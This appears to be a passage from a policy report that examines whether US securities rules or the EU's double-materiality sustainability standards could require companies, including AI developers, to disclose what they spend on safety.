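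SEC staff also review some filings and send companies letters asking for corrections or more detail. They can't compel an answer, but a company that ignores them may wait longer for approval to raise money. In serious cases the agency can seek fines, recover illegal profits or bar someone from serving as a director. GAO found that between 1999 and 2003 the staff reviewed only about 8 to 20 percent of annual reports each year, although they examined most filings for first sales of shares. A developer's Form S-1 would therefore probably get a closer reading than its later annual reports.

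SEC staff told GAO that they rarely commented on environmental disclosure, and a review of Fortune 500 filings in 2002 found relatively few problems with it. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because a reviewer who has just the filing can't see an amount the company left out, and the SEC kept no record of which subjects its comments covered. For a time the EPA sent the SEC enforcement data every quarter, but the data covered individual plants, and the SEC could not easily tell which listed company owned each one.

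Free access also did not guarantee that people could find the information. The EPA once paid a contractor to identify companies that had failed to disclose environmental lawsuits. Officials checked the results and found that many of the companies had disclosed them, sometimes in an earlier filing or in words the contractor had not searched for. GAO had similar trouble with the 20 utilities, which discussed carbon limits in several different sections.

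After GAO's investigation, the SEC began publishing its letters and the companies' replies, starting with filings from August 2004, so outsiders can now see what its staff questioned. Some checks on companies' financial reporting may soon weaken, however. According to A&O Shearman, the SEC has proposed to exempt more companies from having an auditor vouch for their internal financial controls, though their accounts would still need an audit. About 81 percent of reporting companies would fall below the new size threshold, and every newly listed company would get lighter requirements for at least five years.

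### Cybersecurity and research spending

The cybersecurity rule the SEC adopted in 2023 did not require companies to disclose what they spent on security. They had to describe how they managed the risk of attack and who oversaw that work, and to report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it was material. Two companies could describe much the same committees and procedures even if one had a security budget of $5 million and the other $500 million.

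There are decent reasons to leave the budget out, since security spending is a weak guide to how secure a company is and a low figure might attract attackers. Incidents are closer to what readers want to know about. But the duty to report them also depends on investor materiality, so a very large company could decide that a breach that harmed many thousands of customers did not matter enough to shareholders to require reporting.

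Research and development is the opposite case, because companies publish the amount without its purpose. US accounting rules require companies to disclose the total research cost they charge against income each year. The figure is audited, free to read and reasonably comparable between US companies. Comparisons across borders are harder, because companies using international accounting rules record some development costs as assets instead of immediate expenses. Dinh, Eierle and colleagues found, in a study of research-intensive companies listed in Germany from 2000 to 2007, that this treatment was associated with larger errors and wider disagreement in analysts' earnings forecasts.

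Accountants define research by the kind of activity, whatever its aim. An experiment to make an AI model more capable and an experiment to test whether it would help someone build a weapon can both count toward the same total. If a developer's research costs rose from $8 billion to $10 billion while its safety research fell from $400 million to $200 million, the published total would show only the increase. If another rule produced the safety figure, the total would still be useful for calculating safety's share of research spending. The success of the research total also suggests that an investor-based rule can produce a reliable number when accountants have agreed on the category and auditors check it.

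### Materiality or definition?

If the SEC deleted only the word "material" from the pollution rule, every company that files with the agency would have to report a figure, even if it was zero. Readers would no longer have to guess why a company gave no figure or why only some companies volunteered one. The change would also remove the blind spot that Georgiev found at very large companies.

Without the materiality condition, companies would still publish forecasts, and each would still decide what counted as pollution control. *Ambiguity of financial environmental information* (2017), a case study of a Finnish energy company, describes the same difficulty with precise-looking spending figures in voluntary reporting, where no SEC materiality test applied.

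With a better definition alone, few companies would have to report if Cho and colleagues are right that most of the amounts were immaterial. Those that did might report actual spending, including staff costs, under standard headings that an auditor could check. In 2024 the SEC adopted more standardised disclosure rules for climate risks, also largely subject to materiality. In May 2026 it proposed to rescind those rules in full, according to The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026).

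Regulation S-K sets a fixed dollar threshold for reporting environmental penalties. Until 2020, a company had to report any environmental case brought by a government that might cost it $100,000 or more in sanctions, whether or not the amount was material. The SEC then raised the threshold to $300,000 and let companies choose a higher one, up to $1 million or 1 percent of current assets, whichever is less. So a very large company may be free to omit $50 million of spending on pollution prevention even though it must report a possible $1 million fine.

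The penalty rule covers companies far better than the spending rule does, but it is also loosely defined. When GAO examined it, the threshold did not count cleanup costs or the cost of environmental projects a company agreed to carry out in exchange for a smaller fine. A company could settle a case for a $90,000 penalty and a $5 million project and stay below the threshold.

Even this fixed threshold may not last. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) ordered a review of the whole regulation in January. He is considering a general exemption for immaterial items. This would make little difference to the pollution-spending figure, which companies can already omit as immaterial, but it would let the largest companies stop reporting the smaller penalties.

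## May a securities regulator require figures for the public's sake?

Congress has given the SEC power to add to the disclosures that companies must make, but lawyers disagree about how far that power goes. Under section 7 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company's registration statement must contain the items Congress listed, plus any other information the SEC requires as "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The SEC could perhaps require a safety-spending figure for the sake of people who live near a plant, but only if the public interest counts separately from the protection of investors.

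The wording for annual reports is narrower. Section 13 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 refers to the "proper protection of investors" and to fair dealing in the security, but not to the public interest. Section 13 does let the SEC require companies to keep their earlier registration information current, and the section that governs that information includes the public-interest phrase. Still, the SEC would have a slightly better textual case for adding a new item to a developer's Form S-1 than to its later annual reports.

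### The case for a narrow power

The current commission makes the fullest official case for a narrow power in the SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), its proposal to withdraw the climate rules of 2024. The argument runs in five steps:

1. Congress itself listed what companies must disclose. The 1933 Act has 32 items and the 1934 Act has 12 categories, and all of them concern a company's business, finances, securities or managers.
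2. Anything the SEC adds must be comparable to the items on those lists.
3. The words "public interest" take their meaning from the purposes of the statute, which are to protect investors and keep securities markets working well.
4. What reasonable investors have in common is an interest in financial returns.
5. A figure that only third parties need is therefore outside the SEC's power, however useful it may be.

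The third step has good support. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a duty to serve the public interest did not let an energy regulator regulate the hiring practices of the companies it oversaw. The Court said the words "public interest" did not give the regulator a general licence to promote public welfare. For the fourth step, Atkins quotes a March 2026 speech by fellow commissioner Hester Peirce. She accepted that people may also consider other things when investing, but said that considering economic returns is what makes someone an investor.

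The second step is weaker. The phrase "of comparable character" comes from the 1934 Act, where it limits what the SEC may require in place of categories that don't fit a class of companies. Section 7 of the 1933 Act refers only to "such other information". The SEC applies the limit to both Acts by reading them together. That reading is plausible because the agency has long run them as one disclosure system, but Congress did not write the limit into Section 7. The agency also concedes that the provisions behind the climate rules never mention materiality, which it treats as a guide to whether a rule protects investors.

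Sharfman, in *The Ascertainable Standards that Define the Boundaries of the SEC’s Rulemaking Authority*, reaches a similar result by treating the public interest as a maximisation problem, in which the SEC should maximise investor protection subject to a hard constraint (its rules must promote efficiency, competition and capital formation) and a soft one (materiality). He accepts that many existing SEC rules would probably fail this test. He also quotes a constitutional argument from the law professor Sean Griffith, who argues that courts leniently review a rule compelling companies to speak if its purpose is uncontroversially to protect investors, and review it more strictly if it isn't. If Griffith is right, the SEC would make a rule harder to defend by openly requiring a figure for the neighbours' benefit.

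### The case for a broad power

Lee, the former commissioner, points out that the same text does not limit section 7 to material information, so in her view the SEC need not prove that each item it requires is material. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made much the same argument in 2021. Georgiev (2022), in *The SEC's Climate Disclosure Rule*, adds that *TSC* and *Basic* do not constrain the agency when it writes disclosure rules. Those cases were about when a company is liable for a misleading statement or omission.

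The SEC's own practice is the best evidence that a regulator may require such figures. A listed company must publish its chief executive's pay in dollars, even when the sum is trivial compared with its profits. It must also report transactions with its directors above a fixed dollar amount. Georgiev points out that Peirce praised the existing framework in her 2022 dissent from the climate proposal but also objected to established requirements on executive pay, dealings with insiders and environmental litigation. A court that adopted her view would cast doubt on many settled rules.

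The SEC now replies that these rules grew out of Congress's lists of required disclosures. The 1933 Act already required companies to disclose what they paid their officers and directors, because Congress worried that managers would enrich themselves, and the later rules filled in the details. The agency attributes its environmental rules to the National Environmental Policy Act. This reply is convincing for pay and fairly convincing for insider dealings, but it also makes pay a poor precedent for safety spending, which was on neither list.

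The executive pay rules show that the SEC may require a figure that is immaterial to a particular company. They don't show that it may require one that no investor wants, because shareholders vote on directors and have an obvious interest in what managers are paid. Georgiev himself defends the climate rule as a service to investors and markets, and rejects the premise that it pursued environmental goals. Even the rule's environmental supporters argued for it in investors' terms. When the SEC moved to repeal it, a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council told the AP that "climate risk is financial risk" (*SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas*, 2026). The two sides disagree about how much the SEC may require on investors' behalf, but hardly anyone argues that it may require a figure solely for third parties.

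### The environmental petition of 1971

The SEC has previously considered a broad mandate to disclose spending. In June 1971 the Natural Resources Defense Council and two corporate responsibility groups asked it to make companies describe the pollution from each major activity and their plans to correct it. They also wanted companies that made public claims about employing women and minorities to provide figures. The SEC declined to propose their rules, and the groups sued in March 1973. The next month the agency adopted only a limited rule on disclosing the material financial effects of environmental laws, and the groups widened their suit to challenge how it had reached that decision.

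The trial judge, Charles Richey, held that the SEC had "broad rulemaking authority" over disclosure and had not followed proper procedure, according to the summary of *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (D.D.C. 1974). He told the SEC to find out how many "ethical investors" wanted the information and what they could do with it. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Corporate Disclosure of Environmental Information* (1975) noted that the SEC had never before held a formal hearing on such investors' interests. The SEC then held nineteen days of hearings, heard 54 presentations and received 353 written comments, compiling a record of more than 10,000 pages.

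One of the five options the SEC considered would have made companies disclose all their capital spending and expenses for environmental purposes. This would have given a nearly complete spending figure, including wages and running costs as well as equipment. The SEC's staff thought the option had wide support among commenters, though the appeals court later found little organised or documented support for it. The agency rejected all five options, and in 1976 required only an estimate of material capital spending on pollution control.

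The SEC's reasons went beyond legal authority. It found no agreed way to describe a company's environmental effects, so the fuller disclosures that the petitioners wanted would not have let readers compare companies. A staff paper, SEC (1975), warned that the extra material might obscure what companies already had to report. Commenters also named more than 100 social matters that ethical investors supposedly cared about, and the SEC saw no principle for choosing among them unless Congress supplied one.

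The SEC found that the information might do some good. Investors lacked objective information on companies' environmental practices, and shareholder proposals had often changed a company's behaviour even when they lost by a wide margin. The SEC concluded that investors wanted such facts mainly to decide how to vote. It also said that economic matters were somewhat less central under section 14(a) of the 1934 Act, which governs the documents sent to shareholders before a vote. Those documents were therefore the most promising place for a social disclosure. The present commission is much less receptive and has proposed to end the shareholder-proposal rule as beyond its power under the same section.

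Richey ruled against the SEC again, and the SEC appealed. McGowan (1979), writing for a unanimous appeals court in Washington, reversed him in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Supporters of a broad power can quote McGowan's statement that Congress gave the agency "broad discretionary powers" to require information beyond what the statutes specify. He relied on a 1934 Senate report that referred to the commission's "complete discretion" over corporate reports.

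The opinion also supports the case against a broad power. The White House's environmental council had proposed disclosures that would interest people other than investors, and McGowan wrote that the proposal "lacked adequate grounding in the securities laws". Because the SEC had refused to act, the court had to decide only whether the refusal was reasonable, not whether the agency could have adopted the full rule. McGowan's remarks on discretion are some evidence of a broad power, but they are not a ruling that the SEC may serve the public at large.

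### The climate rules of 2024

The SEC came closest to newly requiring companies to disclose spending in March 2024, when its three Democratic commissioners outvoted its two Republicans to adopt the climate rules. Most public attention went to greenhouse gas emissions, but the rules also required companies to report actual sums in a note to their audited financial statements.

Companies would have reported their costs from severe weather and other natural conditions, including storms, floods, drought and wildfires. They would have reported costs charged against the year's income if these totaled at least 1 percent of pre-tax profit or loss and at least $100,000. For costs recorded on the balance sheet, the thresholds were 1 percent of shareholders' equity and $500,000. A loss counted the same as a profit of equal size, so a developer that lost $2 billion before tax would have reported costs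 charged against income if they totaled $20 million or more.

This test would have replaced each company's own judgement with a fixed calculation, but the threshold still rose with the company's size. If storms cost the developer and the conglomerate in the earlier example $300 million each, the developer, with $6 billion of pre-tax income, would have had to report the sum because its threshold was $60 million. The conglomerate would not have had to report it because its threshold was $1.2 billion.

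The weather figure also measured harm to the company rather than harm it caused others. Another part of the rules, closer to safety spending, required a company with a climate target that materially affected its business to disclose its material expenditures towards meeting that target. A similar rule for AI would require a developer that had publicly committed to a safety programme to report what the programme cost, if the sum was material.

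The SEC now argues that the 1 percent thresholds prove the rules were not about material information. It adds that the weather figures would not have been very comparable, because companies would have counted different expenditures. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but tightening the definition would address it better than repealing the rules.

The agency also makes an objection that would apply to almost any public-interest disclosure. It says that detailed disclosure rules on a single risk would lead every company to devote board time, staff and money to that risk, and so would regulate management, which is traditionally a matter for state law. Fung and colleagues describe an action cycle in which the purpose of disclosure is to change what companies do. The objection is stronger against the climate rules' requirements to disclose how boards oversee risk than against a requirement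 to disclose only a spending figure, but it would also apply to the figure if publishing it shamed companies into hiring more safety staff.

The rules have never taken effect. Challengers sued at once, and the SEC suspended the rules in April 2024. It stopped defending them in March 2025, and that September the federal appeals court paused the case until the agency either reconsidered the rules or defended them again. The SEC proposed full repeal on May 29, 2026. More than 19,000 comments arrived by August, most of them form letters, and on August 31 the agency told the court it was still reviewing them, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). No court has ruled on whether the SEC had the power to adopt the rules.

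### What *Loper Bright* changed

When a court takes up the question, it will owe the SEC less deference than it once would have. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024 and told judges to find the best reading themselves. The SEC now faults the 2024 commission for not finding the best reading of the statute.

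*Loper Bright* makes an ambitious disclosure rule riskier, but it doesn't in itself favour the narrow reading. A court need not defer to the view that either the current commission or the last one took of its power. The Court also recognised that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion, and it named "appropriate", which is in the section 7 phrase, as a word that can do this. A judge could conclude that Congress left the SEC to choose what to require, and then check only whether the agency had stayed within its bounds.

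The "major questions" doctrine is probably the greater obstacle. Under it, the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. The SEC says the climate rules were such a matter, and estimates that repeal would save companies about $4.9 billion a year. Requiring a few dozen developers to report one line of spending would cost far less. Opponents would have to rely on the political importance of AI, and a court might well find that requiring a single spending figure does not decide anything important about how the country governs AI.

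The repeal could also limit later commissions, depending on its legal grounds. If the SEC repeals the rules only because it considers them bad policy, later commissions can adopt new ones with a good explanation. If a court upholds the repeal because the statutes forbid such rules, that reading will bind later commissions within the court's jurisdiction. *SEC Climate Rescission* (Dewey, 2026) notes that the proposal makes both arguments and raises questions that go well beyond climate.

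### When Congress gives the order

These doubts don't arise when Congress tells the SEC to collect information for a public purpose. The agency said in 1975 that it could consider wider goals to carry out a specific mandate from Congress. That December, two years after the Arab oil embargo, Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act. The government wanted a reliable national database on oil and gas, but producers kept their accounts differently. The Act required the SEC to make sure they followed common accounting practices so that officials could compile the data.

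Congress named the kinds of cost it wanted separated, including exploration, development, production and unsuccessful drilling. It let the SEC rely on the accounting profession's standard-setter for the details. The SEC eventually let producers use either of two accounting methods, one of which treats more drilling costs as assets than the other. To deal with this difference, a 1982 standard required listed producers with significant oil and gas operations to disclose what they had spent on acquiring property, exploration and development, regardless of whether they had recorded the spending as an asset or an expense.

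The oil and gas disclosures are a useful model for safety spending. Two AI developers might treat the same secure computing facility differently in their accounts, but a rule that counted all costs incurred would give comparable figures. The model is weaker on verification, because companies generally label their oil and gas disclosures unaudited. It is also harder to identify an hour spent on safety than a well that finds no oil.

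In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress used securities filings for public purposes three more times. Section 1502 covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, whose trade was helping to finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that need these minerals for their products must inquire into where the minerals came from. Filings under the law describe these inquiries but include no standard figure for what they cost. A federal appeals court struck down part of the SEC's rule under the First Amendment because it made companies say that their products had not been found "conflict free". An order from Congress therefore settles whether the SEC has authority to require a disclosure, but companies may still have constitutional objections.

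Section 1503 followed an explosion that killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. It requires listed mine operators to report their safety violations, deaths and the total penalties regulators propose, whether or not the information is material to investors. These figures are about safety failures, and a company can report all of them without revealing what it spends on prevention.

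The mine-safety agency already published most of this information on its website, which made it unusually easy to isolate the effect of requiring it in financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with other mines, before and after the law. Once the records had to appear in financial reports, citations at the affected mines fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent. The paper found evidence that the requirement had its effects partly through the stock market's response.

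The result is encouraging for anyone who wants public-interest figures in investors' documents, because publishing the facts there seems to have mattered even though they were not new. But listed mining companies may have had other reasons to improve after Upper Big Branch, whose owner was listed, and a comparison with unlisted mines can't fully rule these out. The disclosures were also counts of violations and injuries. Readers know that fewer injuries are better, but can't tell as easily whether a larger safety budget is.

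Section 1504 is the only one of the three that requires spending figures. Oil, gas and mining companies must report what they pay governments in taxes, royalties, fees and bonuses, so that citizens of resource-rich countries can see what their governments receive. A court threw out the SEC's first implementing rule in 2013, Congress cancelled the second in 2017, and the agency adopted the third in December 2020. The third rule exempts payments under $100,000 and lets companies group their projects more broadly than the earlier rules did. Companies filed their first reports in 2024, fourteen years after the law passed.

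By then Europe and Canada had their own versions, so the best evidence on this kind of figure comes from there. Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment Policies Abroad*, compared companies that had to publish their payments with competitors that did not. The companies that had to publish began paying host governments more, especially where they were more exposed to public shaming. They also invested less and won fewer extraction licences than their competitors.

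Publishing a sum can therefore change what companies pay, even when the people the disclosure is meant to serve own none of their shares. The loss of licences shows the drawback of covering only some companies. If only listed AI developers had to publish their safety spending, some business might likewise move to developers that could keep theirs private.

### The 2026 review

The commission's current plans would instead reduce required disclosure. It has received more than 100 comment letters since Atkins opened his review of Regulation S-K in January. Several large law firms, including Cravath and Sullivan & Cromwell, recommended the general exemption for immaterial items, which he calls a "materiality overlay". Some commenters would exempt executive pay. Atkins said in July that the overlay might help deliver the "minimum effective dose of regulation". He also admitted that it would work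 only if companies dared to omit immaterial items, since many copy whatever their competitors disclose.

In late November, A&O Shearman described the review as apparently line-by-line. The most detailed proposal so far, issued by the SEC on November 13, covers executive pay. Companies must now generally report the cost of guarding an executive's home as a perk. Under the proposal, a company could reasonably conclude that round-the-clock security is part of the chief executive's job and stop reporting the cost, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules* (2026).

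The SEC has more freedom to drop figures it introduced itself than figures required by statute. In Dodd-Frank, Congress ordered companies to publish the ratio between the chief executive's pay and the median employee's. The same proposal would keep that ratio but simplify it, for example by choosing the median from full-time employees in the United States. A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027, when the current administration will have less than two years left, so the SEC's changes may not last.

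### What would need Congress

A willing commission could act on safety spending without new legislation, for example by publishing guidance on when existing rules already require companies to discuss it, as it did for climate change in 2010. Guidance creates no new duty, so only some companies would give a figure.

The SEC could also add a line item for material safety spending, modelled on the one for pollution control. This might pass even the current commission's test. The 1933 Act requires detailed profit-and-loss statements, and the 1934 Act lets the SEC decide how much detail companies give within the listed categories. A breakdown of research costs is much closer to those items than a count of greenhouse gas emissions is. But the National Environmental Policy Act supported the pollution item, whereas the SEC would have to justify an AI item entirely by investors' needs. An item limited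 to material spending could also miss the largest companies.

A line item without that test would depend on the broad reading. The SEC would need evidence that investors use the figure to compare companies, and it would have to persuade a court that owed no deference to its interpretation of the statute. It might win, particularly if the item was short and cheap to comply with, but it would be much less likely to win if it said the figure was for the public.

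The SEC would need an Act of Congress to require a figure whose stated purpose is to inform third parties. Atkins's commission and the commission of 1975 agree on this. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes commissioner Mark Uyeda as saying that Congress "knows how to direct the Commission" when it wants non-financial matters regulated. A short statute could name the categories of cost, as Congress did for oil and gas, and omit any materiality test. But a requirement that applied only to SEC filings would not reach private developers, so Congress would also have to change who must report.

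## What does double materiality add, and does it produce spending figures?

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 already requires companies to report for the benefit of people other than investors, whether or not they sell shares to the public. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) set out what companies must report. Under the double materiality rule, significant effects on people or the environment are enough to make a matter reportable. The standards also call for companies to disclose what they spend on managing those effects, but with so many conditions that a company can comply without giving any amounts.

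### How a company rates its impacts

Suppose a battery recycler earns €600 million a year before tax. If a filter failed, one of its plants could release lead dust over a town of 6,000 people. The company estimates that the chance of this is 2 percent a year and that a release would cost it €6 million in cleanup and compensation, or 1 percent of a year's profit. The expected loss is only €120,000 a year, so few investors would care.

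The impact test starts with effects on the town instead. Under EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), which contains the general requirements, the recycler first has to understand its activities, its business relationships and the people they affect. (EFRAG is the non-profit association that drafts the standards for the European Commission.) The recycler then identifies the harm it has done or might do, and any benefits. It has to look at suppliers and customers as well as its own plants. A manufacturer whose products contain cobalt mined by children is connected to that harm even if several traders stand between it and the mine.

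Next, the recycler rates each harm's severity by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people or how much land it affects) and irremediability (whether anyone could restore them to their earlier state). Any one of these can make a harm severe. Lead can permanently damage children's brains, so the release would rate highly for scale and irremediability, even though its scope of 6,000 people is modest for a large company.

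If the harm has already happened, whether it is material depends on its severity. For a harm that may happen later, the company also weighs likelihood, but severity takes precedence if the harm affects human rights. The recycler would therefore struggle to dismiss the lead release just because the chance is 2 percent. Severity has no such priority under the US test in *Basic*.

Finally, the recycler compares the result with a threshold it chooses itself. The standards set no number, and a reasoned judgement without scoring can be enough. If the recycler decides that permanent harm to more than 100 people is material, it must report the lead risk, however little the risk affects its profits.

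Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway, for example, lists the loss or unlawful disclosure of customers' personal data as an actual negative impact in *Consumers and end-users (ESRS S4)*, because it violates their right to control information about themselves. The entry describes the harm to customers but does not state its cost to the railway.

A company may not subtract its good effects from its bad ones or count preventing its own harm as a good effect. It may, however, take existing safeguards into account when it rates a risk, though not planned ones. If the recycler has fitted a second filter that cuts the chance of a release to 0.01 percent, it may rate the risk with that filter in place, provided it can reasonably assume that the filter works. The risk might then fall below the threshold, and the report would omit the cost of the filter. Effective safety spending could therefore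 lead a company to report less about safety. The standards partly guard against this by making companies consider whether readers would want the information however well the company manages the harm.

### From an impact to a sum of money

Once the recycler reports the lead risk, EFRAG's *ESRS 2* (2026) requires it to describe its key actions to manage the risk. If it has put "significant financial resources" into those actions, it must give the amount for the year, identify the lines or notes in its financial statements that include the money, and give an indicative range for future spending.

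This request is better designed than the SEC's pollution item in two respects. It covers operating as well as capital expenditure, so it counts an inspector's wages as well as the filter. The company also reports what it allocated during the year, whereas under the SEC item it reports an estimate. The link to the accounts also helps, within limits. If the recycler attributes €9 million of its €200 million maintenance bill to lead safety, a reader can find the €200 million in the accounts but has to trust the company for the €9 million.

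The amount can drop out of the report in several ways:

1. The company rates the impact below its own threshold.
2. It has taken no action on the topic. It must then disclose that it has taken none.
3. It decides that the resources are not significant. The requirement gives no percentage or sum.
4. It decides that the amount would not influence anyone's decisions. The standards then forbid it to publish the amount, except as supplementary information that it labels as such.
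5. It withholds the amount because disclosure would seriously damage its commercial position, reveal a trade secret or threaten security.

The word "significant" may matter most, because the requirement doesn't specify what an amount should be compared with. The recycler's €9 million equals 1.5 percent of its pre-tax profit but could be most of what the plant spends on safety. If companies compare such sums with the whole group's spending, very large firms will omit amounts that smaller ones report. Georgiev found this problem in American filings, and here it would occur under a rule meant partly for the public.

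Readers can tell when some amounts have been withheld. A company that withholds an amount as commercially harmful, secret or sensitive must disclose that it has used the exemption for that item, and must reconsider the decision every year. It can't justify a claim of commercial harm by pointing out that rivals outside the EU don't have to report. But a company that omits an amount as insignificant or immaterial doesn't have to disclose the omission. So when an action has no amount beside it, readers may not know why, much as GAO's investigators could not tell what a missing pollution figure meant.

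The standards also let companies describe non-financial resources in other units, such as full-time staff. This suits safety work, much of which is staff time, and an AI developer could presumably report computing power the same way. But different units make comparison harder, because a reader can't tell whether a developer that reports €40 million is doing more than one that reports 120 staff.

The EU simplified the standards in 2026 but kept the request for spending figures. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), EFRAG's draft removed 61 percent of the mandatory data points. EFRAG's *Comparative Table* (2025) sets the simplified text beside the original. The final version lets companies give a range for future resources, where the 2023 rule called for an amount. They may also report only plans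 they have already approved and announced. Better Regulation, a legal database, reproduces a 2023 provision that let companies show capital and operating expenditure in a table. That table is still optional, although a compulsory one would have made the figures much easier to compare.

The Commission made a bigger change. EFRAG had advised that companies should not be required to disclose immaterial information, but the Commission prohibited them from disclosing it, according to IBR-IRE's *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS (3 July 2026) vs EFRAG Technical* (2026). IBR-IRE, the Belgian auditors' institute, expects shorter reports that read less like checklists, and thinks companies will need to document more carefully why they left something out. The prohibition probably makes it harder to compile a complete series of spending figures, since a cautious company can no longer include an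 amount by default.

The EU Taxonomy, a legal classification of environmentally sustainable activities, instead has companies report the percentages of their capital and operating expenditure that relate to activities meeting set criteria. Unlike the ESRS amounts, these percentages have a common definition and a denominator, but they measure green investment and would not include the cost of testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour.

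### The first reports

The first companies reported in 2025 on their 2024 financial year. According to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026), they were large "public-interest entities" (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) with more than 500 employees. EFRAG compared a sample of their reports, interviewed companies and ran two field tests before it revised the standards. The Commission's account of that work doesn't include the number of companies that gave a monetary amount for their actions, which would be the simplest evidence of whether the request for spending figures works.

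EU lawmakers wanted clearer instructions on materiality partly because they feared that auditors were inadvertently encouraging companies to report unnecessary information or spend too much on deciding what was material. Mondaq's *EU Commission Adopts Revised ESRS* (2026) describes significant confusion about which human rights incidents companies had to disclose. The revised standards cover only substantiated and verified incidents.

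That change also affects how useful a spending figure would be. Readers need something to compare it with, such as a count of incidents. But EFRAG's *ESRS S4* (2026), the standard on consumers, treats an incident as verified only when a court, an administrative authority or the OECD has formally found that it happened. A company could therefore report higher spending on customer safety for several years before the first year's incidents appeared alongside it.

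Companies must still obtain independent assurance of their reports, as White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* (2026) notes. The required level is "limited" assurance, under which the reviewer states whether anything suggests that the report is materially wrong. This is weaker than the opinion in an ordinary financial audit, but more than most American companies get for their pollution estimates. IBR-IRE expects reviewers to focus on the reasoning behind a company's materiality decisions and the documents that support them. A reviewer can check that the recycler followed its own method and that its €9 million fits within the maintenance bill, but would find it much harder to establish that another company would have counted the same things.

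Company reports may become harder to compare before they become easier to compare, because for financial year 2026 companies can use the old standards, the old standards with some of the new exemptions, or the revised standards, as long as they disclose which they chose. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, supported simplification in a February 2026 opinion but warned that permanent exemptions could harm data quality. IBR-IRE accepts that some information, including on workers and communities in supply chains, may come later or be less comparable.

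### Who must report after the Omnibus

The simplification was part of Omnibus I, a package that also changed which companies have to report. The original directive covered companies that met two of three criteria: 250 employees, a balance sheet of €25 million and turnover of €50 million. Now a company must have more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026). The change cut the number of companies covered by about 90 percent, according to ESG Today's *European Commission Adopts Finalized Corporate Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026).

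The directive making these changes took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law (Linklaters, *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU*, 2026). The revised standards followed on 10 November 2026.

| Financial year | Reports published | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2027 | Companies already reporting choose among the three sets of rules |
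| 2027 | 2028 | The revised standards apply to all EU companies above the new thresholds |
| 2028 | 2029 | Large non-EU groups are expected to report for the first time |

Non-EU groups matter most for AI, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. According to Mondaq's *EU Finalizes Streamlined ESRS And New Voluntary Reporting Standard* (2026), such a group must report if it had more than €450 million of turnover in the EU in each of the last two financial years and has an EU subsidiary or branch with turnover of more than €200 million. A developer that earned €1 billion a year in the EU, €300 million of it through an Irish subsidiary, would have to report. It would not have to if it sold nearly everything from California and kept only a small office in Dublin. Non-EU companies with securities listed in the EU can fall under the same thresholds as EU companies, according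 to DLA Piper's *EU Omnibus I Directive amending CSRD and CSDDD entered into force* (2026).

The rules for non-EU groups are still a draft. EFRAG's *ESRS-40a Exposure Draft* (2026) includes separate standards on affected communities and on consumers. EFRAG closed its consultation on 31 October and expects to send its advice to the Commission in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Revised ESRS And Voluntary Sustainability Reporting Standards Become Final* (2026). The Commission could change the draft, as it changed EFRAG's advice on the main standards.

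All these thresholds measure company size, which is a poor guide to danger. An EU developer with 900 employees and €2 billion in revenue would not have to report, however dangerous its models were. Such a company is plausible because AI companies can earn a great deal with few staff. Large companies that already report may also skip the most relevant standards, those on communities and consumers, for financial years before 2027. Many of them may therefore publish nothing about spending to protect either group until 2028.

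### Objections to the European approach

Companies rate their own impacts, so a company that would rather not discuss a danger has a reason to rate it low. Lee made the same complaint about investor materiality in the United States. The European standards constrain this judgement more. They define severity and treat the results of consulting affected people as a key input. A company must also describe its method and any thresholds, so outsiders can criticise them, and a reviewer examines the result.

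These safeguards still leave the company a lot of discretion. It does not have to search exhaustively for impacts or talk to affected people specifically for the assessment. The revised standards also encourage it to judge whole topics "top-down" from its business model, without examining each impact separately. If the company concludes that climate change is immaterial, it has to explain why, but it does not have to do so for other topics. A developer that decided its models posed no material danger to the public could therefore mostly leave readers to infer this from the topic's absence.

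Another complaint is that the reports have too many kinds of reader to serve any of them well. Their users include investors, lenders, business partners, trade unions, employers' organisations and civil society groups. The recycler's neighbours aren't on the list, although a union or charity that uses the report can represent them. The standards are meant to meet the needs of groups of users, not every individual need.

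A spending figure can be useful even when its audience is broad, as the disclosures of extraction payments showed. But those disclosures covered one kind of payment in a dedicated report, and campaigners knew where to look. The recycler's €9 million would be one amount among many in a long sustainability statement. A local newspaper could use it, but only if someone found it and knew what a similar plant spends.

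The complaint about cost is the best quantified. EFRAG estimated that its draft would save companies an average of 34 percent of their reporting costs between 2027 and 2031, or about €3.7 billion. That implies costs of roughly €11 billion over five years under the old standards. Savings for suppliers and others in the value chain would bring the total savings to about €4.7 billion. The final rules may save somewhat more or less than the draft.

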